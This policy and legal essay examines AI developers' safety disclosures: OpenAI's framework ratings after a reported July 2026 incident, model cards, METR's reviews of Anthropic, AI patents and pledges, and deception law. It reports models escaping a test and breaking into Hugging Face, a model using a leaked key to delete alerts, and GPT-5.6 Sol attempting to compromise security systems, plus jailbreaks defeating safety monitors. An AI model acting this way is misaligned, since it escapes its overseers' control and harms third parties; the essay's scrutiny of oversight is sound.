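In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Several safety experts thought this showed the models had reached the Critical level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*). At that level, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards such a model needs.

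A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston said that "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, but he thought the words "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because the flaws in this incident may not have included the most serious kind. One incident is also weak evidence about "many" critical systems. However, both qualifiers appear only in the first definition. The second is easier to satisfy, since the models had only a general goal and worked out how to pursue it themselves. In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world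 systems", which comes close to conceding that the strategy was new.

Under the second definition, the incident was good evidence of a Critical capability, but not proof. Nobody has defined "hardened", and Hugging Face did detect and stop the intrusion. OpenAI also attributed the incident to a combination of models, while the definition is about what a single model can do. OpenAI could not fairly discount the result on the grounds that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks, since the framework says to test for dangerous abilities that way.

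OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but a spokesperson promised a thorough review and a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the August post does not name. In September, OpenAI called Astra, which had no part in the incident, the first model it was "designating" as Critical. So OpenAI had not designated the prototype as Critical, but neither post explains why it fell short of that rating.

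Whether OpenAI complied with the rule to halt development depends on what the rule covers. If it covers only the dangerous model, OpenAI more or less complied, because it deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. These pauses were a real sacrifice, but they did not halt all development.

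The wording matters even more for Astra. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Read literally, the rule would stop all work on the model. OpenAI could reply that the rule lasts only until it has "specified" the necessary standards, and that it listed stricter controls in the same announcement. On that reading, a company with its standards ready never has to halt. Even then, another part of the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model to sufficiently minimize the risks during development, though OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

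The incident also changed the February argument. Nolan writes that the models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was obvious. Both readings of the disputed sentence require safeguards for a model with long-range autonomy and a High cyber rating. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full cyber ability. It could still say that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", another phrase it never defined.

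By July, OpenAI had named its governance framework as the document that counts under SB 53, so a failure to halt under the Preparedness Framework probably did not violate that law. California's lawsuit over the incident rests on other grounds.

### Whether OpenAI promised to publish risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times since publishing its governance framework, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that the group complained OpenAI had not assigned any of these models a risk tier in any of the framework's four categories. The group was particularly concerned about loss of control, a danger the July incident had just illustrated.

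OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. It had published Preparedness Framework ratings for the models, including Astra's Critical rating.

The allegation combines two claims, and the one about tiers is weak. In the governance framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it does not expressly promise to publish a tier. Harmful manipulation has no tiers for OpenAI to assign, and OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Reading the text against its drafter would not help the Midas Project much, because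 that rule resolves ambiguity and "where appropriate and practicable" plainly gives OpenAI a choice.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI did publish High and Critical ratings that closely match the upper tiers, so mostly just the tier labels are missing.

The Midas Project has a better claim about loss of control. OpenAI writes without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it publishes "details of these assessments", readers should find at least some details about loss of control, with or without a tier. SB 53 separately requires OpenAI to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments at release. The Preparedness Framework ratings don't provide these details, because the framework doesn't rate loss of control as a whole.

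OpenAI could point to its alignment tests. Two days before Astra's release, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to compromise surrounding security systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, and that Astra had never tried. These results are useful information about loss of control, but they measure how models tend to behave, while the tiers depend on whether a model could evade human control if it tried. A well-behaved model could therefore still belong in the top tier. A court would have to decide whether such results count as "details" of the assessment OpenAI described.

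Forlini's account of the missing tiers dates from 14 September, and OpenAI (2026) was still adding to Astra's system card on 29 September. Anyone pursuing the claim would need to check the version that was public on release day and any separate report OpenAI published with it.

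## Read model cards as statements of fact

In a model card, a developer mostly reports work it has already done. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the February dispute, OpenAI gives dozens of test results and a long account of its safeguards, but makes only a handful of promises, most of them to fix flaws that testers had found. Such a card contains few promises that OpenAI could break, but a reader can ask whether it was true and complete when OpenAI published it.

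A model card can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose Acme reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. If Acme tested only in English and knows that the model answers half of the same requests in French, readers will badly underestimate the danger. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as false ones, so the omission could matter legally.

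### Four kinds of sentence

| Kind | Example | What would contradict it | Exposure to a claim of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "The model solved 5 of 100 hacking tasks" | The test logs, or someone repeating the test | High, if the error is big enough to matter |
| Safeguard in place | "A filter blocks questions about nerve agents" | Evidence that the filter was off or skipped some users | Highest, because the company runs the filter and ought to know |
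| Judgement | "We consider the risk low" | Emails showing that the company believed otherwise or had no basis for its view | Low, unless the company hid contrary evidence |
| Statement about the future | "We will add a second filter" | Evidence that the company never planned to | Lowest |

Many errors in measured results are harmless. OpenAI writes in its card that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a hacking exercise called Leaked Token, but the card's table credits GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The card's totals agree with the table, so the sentence is probably a slip. It is false, but it would not change anyone's view of a catastrophic risk.

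Descriptions of safeguards are riskier for a company. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). If a company in that position had written "our classifiers screen every conversation", the sentence would have been false for eleven months. Few readers would have noticed the difference between that and "our classifiers screen every customer's conversation", which might have been true throughout.

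A judgement is harder to attack because no measurement settles it. In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nobody could prove that "very low" would still have been right. But a company that publishes a judgement implies that it has some basis for it, which outsiders can examine. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, questioned the company's use of a staff survey, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility was central to a bigger disagreement later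 in the year.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex card, line by line

The table follows the order of OpenAI's card. The right-hand column gives limits that OpenAI itself disclosed, usually some distance from the headline result.

| What OpenAI reports | Kind | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is about as safe as GPT-5.2-Thinking on forbidden content | Measured result | OpenAI tested conversations, which the model is not meant for |
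| It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of attacking web applications | Measured result | OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges |
| It passed 80% of simulated network attacks | Measured result | One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass, and no defenders fight back |
| It scored 86% on network attacks set by the security firm Irregular | Measured result | Irregular had a "near-final, representative version" |
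| A monitor continuously checks for dangerous cyber requests | Safeguard | It caught 77.8% of violating prompts in a deliberately hard test |
| Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the safeguards | Measured result | They used earlier models |
| OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of Codex | Safeguard | It covers only "standard scaffolds" and reviews the work afterwards |
| The remaining risk is "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement | It rests partly on an internal report that the public can't read |
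| OpenAI will patch the gaps that testers found | Future | No date |

The model's 90% score on CVE-Bench excludes six challenges that OpenAI said it had trouble setting up. Its score on the whole test would have been about 77% if it had failed all six, and about 92% if it had passed them all. OpenAI disclosed the exclusion, so its 90% is honest, but someone who repeats the figure without mentioning the exclusion is claiming more than OpenAI did.

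A score also depends on what the testers count as success. In one simulated attack, the model had to break into a machine without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed on later attempts, and the table shows a "FAIL". The table doesn't show that the model had deleted the alerts on an earlier attempt.

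Irregular and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, both examined the near-final version. OpenAI's claim that this version was "representative" of the released model is a judgement, and it would be more persuasive if the company listed what had changed afterwards.

The people attacking the safeguards tested systems that were further from the released product. They began with GPT-5.2-Thinking in December 2025 and finished with GPT-5.2-Codex in January, so none of them attacked GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reasonably argues that they were mainly testing the monitor, and that it expected a newer model to make no significant difference. But OpenAI changed the monitor's settings several times during the tests, and later changed the policy on what the monitor should block.

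Those testers found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that got forbidden answers to all six sample requests. OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor takes "a high level of effort". But in the same card, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of the test requests when allowed up to 200 tries. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this evidence against its own conclusion. The conclusion is defensible, since the institute's staff are experts and OpenAI could still ban an attacker's account, but the example shows why judgements should be read alongside the measurements.

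In the security section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI writes that it takes steps to prevent theft of the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product it launched in July 2025. The sentence looks like a leftover from an older card. Read literally, it doesn't cover GPT-5.3-Codex, although a more general sentence about "our model weights" follows. Companies reuse a lot of text between cards, so a card may contain descriptions that were true only of an earlier model.

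### What a precautionary rating admits

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity while writing that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold". The decision and the statement are consistent because of how OpenAI used its tests.

OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish on its own. None of OpenAI's three main cyber tests measures that directly. A model that fails any of them is not High, but one that passes all three may or may not be. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

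By giving the rating, OpenAI admitted that the model had passed the tests, that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, and that the safeguards for a High model were therefore "a necessary precaution". It did not admit that the model could carry out such an attack. Someone suing over a hack could not cite the rating as an admission that OpenAI had knowingly released a model that could hack on its own. But the rating would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody there had foreseen the danger.

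The precautionary statement would be very hard to prove false. A critic would have to show that OpenAI had definitive evidence and played it down, or that it had grounds to rule the ability out. In the same card, OpenAI made a claim that is easier to disprove when it wrote that it could "rule out" a High rating for AI self-improvement, which requires the model to match a good mid-career research engineer. One solid demonstration that the model could do that engineer's job would contradict the claim.

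OpenAI was already treating the other GPT-5 models as High in biology. If every new model gets the same rating as a precaution, readers can no longer use it to tell which models are more dangerous, and the test results become more informative than the rating.

### What a model report has to contain

SB 53 requires fairly little in the report that must accompany a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, so two paragraphs might be enough.

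"How far outside evaluators were involved" can cover very different arrangements. METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. A developer could truthfully describe both this arrangement and months of unrestricted testing as an independent evaluation.

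In Europe, a company that has signed the code of practice gives the AI Office a model report with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. California's reports differ mainly in their audience. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that they are public, while companies disclose directly to regulators under the EU's AI Act. A regulator can ask follow-up questions, and the company can tell it things that would help an attacker if published. A customer or journalist probably learns more from the Californian report.

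Most of the interesting material in the GPT-5.3-Codex card goes beyond California's list of required disclosures. SB 53 doesn't specifically require developers to report the number of jailbreaks found or the monitor's error rate. It says only that they are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice. The ban on misleading statements covers these extra disclosures too, so a company that publishes more gives its critics more to check. Leaving out a known flaw is also risky, particularly if the company has just praised the safeguard that has the flaw.

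**Internal models.** A developer must publish a report only when it "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internal models public, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company can therefore use a powerful model in its own research for months without publishing a card. Axios reports that Anthropic has an unreleased "Model 2" that appears stronger than its best Mythos model. The public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

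SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but it has no matching rule for model cards. A good change log gives the date and wording of each edit, so readers can tell what buyers saw on release day. Without one, readers need a saved copy of the original card. Correcting a false statement helps later readers, but the statement was still false before the correction. METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the text it had received and one that took expected revisions into account, with an appendix on how the reviews differed.

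### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are longer than most model cards and cover several models at once, but they contain the same kinds of sentence. For example, the misalignment section of the August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

In the public version of the disputed sentence, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

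METR had access to a private version of the report, which was worded less confidently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

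METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's sentence would be hard to prove false. An indicator of 1.97 is below two, and so was the company's central estimate. The stronger complaint is that the sentence was incomplete, because Anthropic had written down its doubt but left it out of the version most people would read. Under SB 53, Anthropic could answer that it gave its best estimate in good faith. Whether that was reasonable would depend on how much weight a court gave the omission.

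METR's review was part of a larger investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them training metrics, computing figures, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

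METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The estimate is about October, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's statement about July was wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

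METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were better than those for its October review of the August report's misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, though it made no redactions.

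Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he wrote that AI was accelerating the company's work but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Days before the review, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and later that month it said it had done so.

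Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence that METR saw and had to leave out.

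## Read patents by their claims and patent pledges by their conditions

A patent can describe a safeguard in as much detail as a model card does, even if the company that owns the patent never built it. *Evaluating output sequences using an auto-regressive language model neural network* (De Freitas Adiwardana and Shazeer, 2024), a patent owned by Google, describes a language model that writes a possible answer, rates it against one or more criteria, and uses the ratings to decide whether to provide it. The patent shows that Google thought the method was worth protecting, but not whether Google uses it to check its chatbot's answers.

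A lack of patents is equally poor evidence that a company neglects safety. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) covers all 69 of OpenAI's patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) and finds none on alignment methods. OpenAI has a patent on a filter that removes personal information from text and an application on classifying harmful content. Anthropic owns about seventeen families but apparently filed only one of them originally, on an AI agent that operates software. Both companies may keep safety methods secret or publish them for anyone to use. Applications also stay confidential for about eighteen months, so outsiders can't see the newest ones.

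### What each part of a patent does

A patent has a short abstract, a long description, a set of numbered claims and usually some drawings. In return for the right to exclude others, normally for twenty years from filing, the inventors must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Their lawyers usually add many variations. These can support later claims, and publishing them makes it harder for a rival to patent the same ideas.

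Only a patent's claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. Under *Johnson & Johnston v. R.E. Service* (2002), the public may generally use anything that an owner describes in a patent but doesn't claim. A company can therefore describe twenty ways to monitor an AI model in a patent but have rights over only the one it claims.

The leading case on unused patents is *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908). Eastern had a patent on a machine for making self-opening paper bags but did not use the invention. When it sued Continental, a competitor, Continental argued that a court should not protect an idle patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an owner's right to exclude others is "not dependent on his using the device". Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), owners have had to show more to get an order stopping an infringer.

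Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Special Equipment Co. v. Coe* (1945), a patent doesn't give its owner a right to use the invention. Google could patent an improved way to test chatbots and still need permission to use it from a rival with a broader patent on testing them.

### Experiments that nobody has carried out

Patent examiners search for earlier inventions, but they don't normally test whether an invention works. Inventors can get a patent without building anything, and they may include prophetic examples, which describe experiments they have not carried out and the results they expect. A working example reports an experiment that someone has carried out. Under the US patent office's notice *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021), applicants must make clear which examples are prophetic and which are working.

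Verb tense is the main clue to whether an example in a patent reports a real result or only a predicted one. Mondaq's *Mind Your Examples* quotes the patent office's guidance that prophetic (predicted) examples "should not be described using the past tense". Suppose Acme writes in a patent, "The filter blocks 95% of requests for help with nerve agents." This may be only a prediction. If Acme had written that the filter "blocked" 95% of them, it should have results to support the figure. The present tense is a less reliable clue than the past, because inventors may also use it for work they have done.

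A court can refuse to enforce a patent if the inventors misled the patent office, which they can do by describing an experiment in the wrong tense. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Promega* (2003), the inventors on a patent for an enzyme that copies DNA had used the past tense for an experiment they had not performed as written. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, upheld a finding that they had misled the patent office.

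This rule protects the patent office and competitors, but it is only of limited help in judging an AI model's safety. Even a real result, reported in the past tense, may come from a small research model that the company never sold.

### How to read the claims

Someone who wants to know what a patent covers can work through it in four steps:

1. Find the independent claims, the ones that don't refer to another claim. A dependent claim, such as "the method of claim 1, wherein the outputs are text", includes everything in claim 1 and adds a further limit.
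2. List every element of each independent claim. A product infringes only if it has all of them, or an equivalent of any that it lacks.
3. Use the description to work out what the words mean, without adding limits that appear only in the description.
4. Check the examination record, which the patent office publishes, for anything the owner gave up to get the patent.

The third step causes the most trouble. In *Phillips v. AWH Corp* (2005), Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels, useful for building prisons, with "baffles" extending inward from the steel shell. The trial court ruled that a baffle had to be at an oblique or acute angle to the wall, as in the patent's drawings, so panels with baffles at right angles did not infringe. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The description explained that angled baffles could deflect bullets, but claim 1 didn't mention an angle, and a dependent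 claim added the ability to deflect bullets as a further limit, which would have been pointless if every baffle already had to deflect them.

The court preferred evidence from the patent and its examination record to dictionaries. But it admitted that the distinction between interpreting a word and adding a limit to the claim "can be a difficult one to apply in practice" (quoted in Mondaq's *Clarifying the role of intrinsic and extrinsic evidence in patent claim construction*).

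The fourth step matters because examiners often reject an application's first claims as too broad. If Acme responds by adding the words "at least once an hour" to a claim on monitoring AI models, the claim no longer covers systems that monitor once a day. Under *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2002), a court would also presume that Acme can't enforce the claim against those systems by arguing that daily monitoring is equivalent to hourly monitoring.

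### A patent on automated safety testing

*Performance of a Neural Network Using Automatically Uncovered Failure Cases* (2023) is a US patent application on using one AI model to find failures in another. It appears to have led to patent 12,327,421, issued on 10 June 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Saffron Shan Huang* lists that patent under Google with a nearly identical title. The application's description gives Gopher, a language model from Google's DeepMind, as an example of a model to test.

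People can infringe only the claims in a granted patent, which may be narrower than those in the application. The application's claims are still useful for practising reading a patent by its claims, because claim 1 is short and differs from the abstract in important ways.

| | Abstract | Claim 1 of the application |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Adjusting a neural network | Finding the inputs that make it fail |
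| Timing | Before deployment | Any time |
| Source of the test inputs | A second neural network | A second neural network |
| Definition of failure | The output fails "one or more criteria" | The output fails "one or more criteria" |
| Response to a failure | Adjusting the network | None required |

Claim 1 covers a company that finds dangerous answers from its model even if it does nothing about them, whereas an ordinary reader of the abstract would picture the company fixing them before customers can use the model. The step of adjusting the network appears only in claim 16 and two claims that depend on it. The criteria in claim 1 don't have to concern safety and could, for example, concern spelling. Offensive content, misinformation and private information first appear in claim 12.

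PatentVest writes that a patent's legal boundary is "almost always much narrower than the story" in its description. This patent claim is narrower than the abstract in one way, since it covers only tests that a neural network generates, but it is broader about timing and what happens next.

Two hypothetical cases show how the elements work. Acme's chatbot has been on sale for a year. Acme has a language model write 10,000 hostile questions, asks the chatbot these questions, and uses software to flag the ones that get dangerous answers. It files the results and changes nothing. Bolt hires fifty people to write hostile questions for a chatbot it hasn't released, flags the failures with the same software, and retrains the chatbot until the failures stop.

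| Element of claim 1 | Acme | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network generates test inputs | Yes | No, people write them |
| The target network produces an output for each input | Yes | Yes |
| Someone identifies the inputs whose outputs fail the criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Infringes, if the granted claim has the same wording | Yes | Probably not |

Acme could point out that its chatbot was already on sale, while the description repeatedly calls the invention a "pre-deployment evaluation system". That argument is weak after *Phillips* because claim 1 has no limit on timing. Acme would probably also fail if it argued that claim 1 covers only text, because claim 2 adds text as a further limit.

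Bolt lacks the first element, so the owner would have to argue that fifty people are equivalent to a neural network. Courts often ask whether the substitute does substantially the same job in substantially the same way, with substantially the same result. The job and the result are similar, but people do the job in a quite different way, and automatic generation is the point of the invention.

The question would be closer if Bolt replaced its staff with a simple program that filled in blanks in standard questions. The owner could argue that both methods generate tests automatically. But if the owner had added the words "neural network" during examination to distinguish its method from such a program, *Festo* would normally bar that argument.

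Acme would also avoid infringement if Google had to amend claim 1 to include the adjusting step from claim 16 to get its patent, because Acme changed nothing after its tests. Anyone advising a real company would therefore start with the granted claims and the examination record.

Bolt did more for its customers' safety than Acme, but comparing them with claim 1 does not show this. Google could also sue Acme even if Google had never tested any of its own models this way. Readers who want to know what Google tests can check its model cards.

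### OpenAI's promise to use its patents defensively

In a patent pledge, an owner publicly promises to limit how it enforces its patents. OpenAI made one on 11 October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). OpenAI's current page, *Our approach to patents* (2025), begins with a commitment to "broad access, collaboration, and safety for beneficial AI". The operative sentence is the last, in which OpenAI pledges "to only use our patents defensively".

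The pledge lists no beneficiaries and requires no registration, so it seems to protect anyone who meets its conditions. OpenAI withdraws the protection from a party that threatens or asserts a claim, starts a proceeding, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) concludes that these exceptions are very broad.

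Suppose Acme builds a privacy filter much like the one OpenAI has patented. If Acme then sues OpenAI for copying its articles, it has asserted a claim, though one about copyright. Acme could argue that "a claim" in a patent pledge means a patent claim, but the sentence has no such limit. It is also unclear whether "against us" applies to the whole list or only to helping someone else. On the second reading, Acme could lose its protection by suing a company unconnected to OpenAI.

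The condition about harm is even looser. OpenAI did not require the harm to be unlawful, serious or intended, so the condition would obviously cover stealing users' passwords, but it might also cover winning OpenAI's customers with a cheaper filter. OpenAI also didn't define "defensively". The term clearly covers a countersuit against a company that has sued OpenAI over patents, and it might also cover a suit against a company that OpenAI expects will sue it.

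Some conditions seem reasonable. If OpenAI promised never to enforce its patents, it could not use them to countersue a rival that sued it. According to Bloomberg Law, attorneys thought the pledge might mean that OpenAI was preparing for lawsuits from competitors and from patent-assertion entities, firms that make money by enforcing patents. Countersuits are little use against such firms because they usually sell no products that could infringe.

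But OpenAI could have kept that deterrent with a much narrower exception. In its 2013 Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge, Google listed the patents it covered and reserved the right to end the protection mainly for those who sued it over patents. *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?* (Crouch, 2024) compares OpenAI's promise with Elon Musk's 2014 promise about Tesla's patents, which also left many questions unanswered, and suggests that OpenAI's may turn out to be mostly public relations.

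The pledge covers only patents. Law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. The pledge also does not require OpenAI to share a safety method or explain how to build one.

### Later owners and changes of mind

OpenAI did not specify whether its pledge would bind a company that bought its patents. American courts generally hold that a buyer takes a patent subject to existing licenses, so Acme would want a court to treat the pledge as a license. The buyer would argue that OpenAI had made a promise only about its own conduct. In *Datatreasury v. Wells Fargo* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a buyer was not bound by an earlier owner's agreement to arbitrate disputes, because that agreement did not concern the right to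 use the invention. A promise not to sue is much closer to a license than an arbitration clause is, but the conditions on OpenAI's pledge make the comparison less certain.

Regulators have occasionally acted when a patent owner broke a licensing promise. In 1994 National Semiconductor promised a standards body that it would license a networking technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. A later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, knew of the promise but demanded more. The FTC challenged this in 2008, and the company agreed in a settlement to restore the original offer. That promise named a price and a technology, so it was much easier to enforce than OpenAI's would be. Google avoided the problem of later owners in its 2013 pledge by promising to make any buyer of the listed patents accept the same terms.

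OpenAI also set no duration and did not address withdrawal, and Moderna's pledge shows why those omissions matter. In October 2020, Moderna announced that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. It narrowed the pledge in March 2022 and later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. In 2024, the UK High Court held that the pledge did not protect them after the change, although the World Health Organization didn't declare the global emergency over until May 2023. *OpenAI's Patent Pledge*, an article that applies the ruling to OpenAI, describes the ruling as the first judicial analysis of whether such pledges are enforceable and what they mean. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, but a company that relies on a pledge with no stated duration should expect the owner to claim at least as much freedom to change it as Moderna had.

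### Whether reliance makes a pledge enforceable

Jorge Contreras, a law professor who has long studied patent pledges, argued in Patent Progress' *Patent Pledges Outside Standards Setting Organizations* (2013) that contract law fits them badly because a statement on a website lacks the offer, acceptance and exchange that a contract needs. Promissory estoppel lets people enforce some promises they have relied on, but Acme would have to show that it relied on this particular promise, and many companies build products without reading their rivals' patent pages.

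Acme would be in a better position as a defendant. Under *A.C. Aukerman v. R.L. Chaides Construction* (1992), a patent owner can lose the right to enforce its patent against a company if it misled the company into believing it wouldn't, the company relied on this, and enforcement would now materially harm the company. An email showing that an Acme engineer chose the filter's design because of the pledge would be excellent evidence of reliance. OpenAI would reply that nobody could reasonably rely on a promise with such broad exceptions.

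In *Patent Pledges* (2015), Contreras sorted pledges into four types by the owner's motives and the intended effect on other companies. He argued that courts should enforce only those likely to make others rely on them. He has also proposed that courts presume the market relied on such a pledge unless the owner proves otherwise, so Acme wouldn't have to find an email showing that it relied on the pledge. The presumption comes from securities fraud cases, where investors don't have to prove that they read a false statement if it affected the share price.

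OpenAI's pledge is a borderline case under his test. OpenAI wrote that it supports "the efforts of others" in developing AI models, which invites them to use its technology. But a careful company would hesitate to spend millions on a product if OpenAI could later decide that the product harmed OpenAI and sue for patent infringement.

Contreras also wanted a public registry where patent owners could record pledges they meant to be binding. It would help most when a pledge's wording or a patent's owner changes, because a buyer could hardly deny knowing about a registered pledge. Until such a registry exists, a company whose product depends on an OpenAI patent would be safer asking for a signed license.

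## Check whether a safety claim can be punished as deception

Acme sells a chatbot to hospitals and says on its website that its staff watch every experimental model around the clock, but nobody watches at weekends. No statute or contract requires Acme to monitor anything, so nobody can force it to add weekend monitoring. But a hospital may have chosen Acme because of that claim, and a consumer protection agency can take Acme to court for misleading the hospital.

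A deception case depends on whether the sentence gave people a false impression, not on whether Acme owed anyone the monitoring. Acme could therefore satisfy the law in future by deleting the sentence, without adding any monitoring of its models.

### The federal and Californian tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy statement from 1983, the agency treats something as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

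1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, which means it is likely to affect their choices.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money. For AI developers, the third condition, materiality, is probably the most open to argument. Someone who uses a chatbot to write birthday messages may not care how its maker tests unreleased models, while a hospital with patient records on its network probably does. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, though by safety it mostly meant the safety of the product's users.

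California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers more. It has three branches, and a plaintiff needs only one of them.

| Branch | What a plaintiff must show | How it could apply to Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | A business practice broke some other law | SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a frontier developer manages catastrophic risk |
| Unfair | The practice does more harm than good, or offends an established public policy | Acme ran dangerous experiments with nobody watching, whatever its website said |
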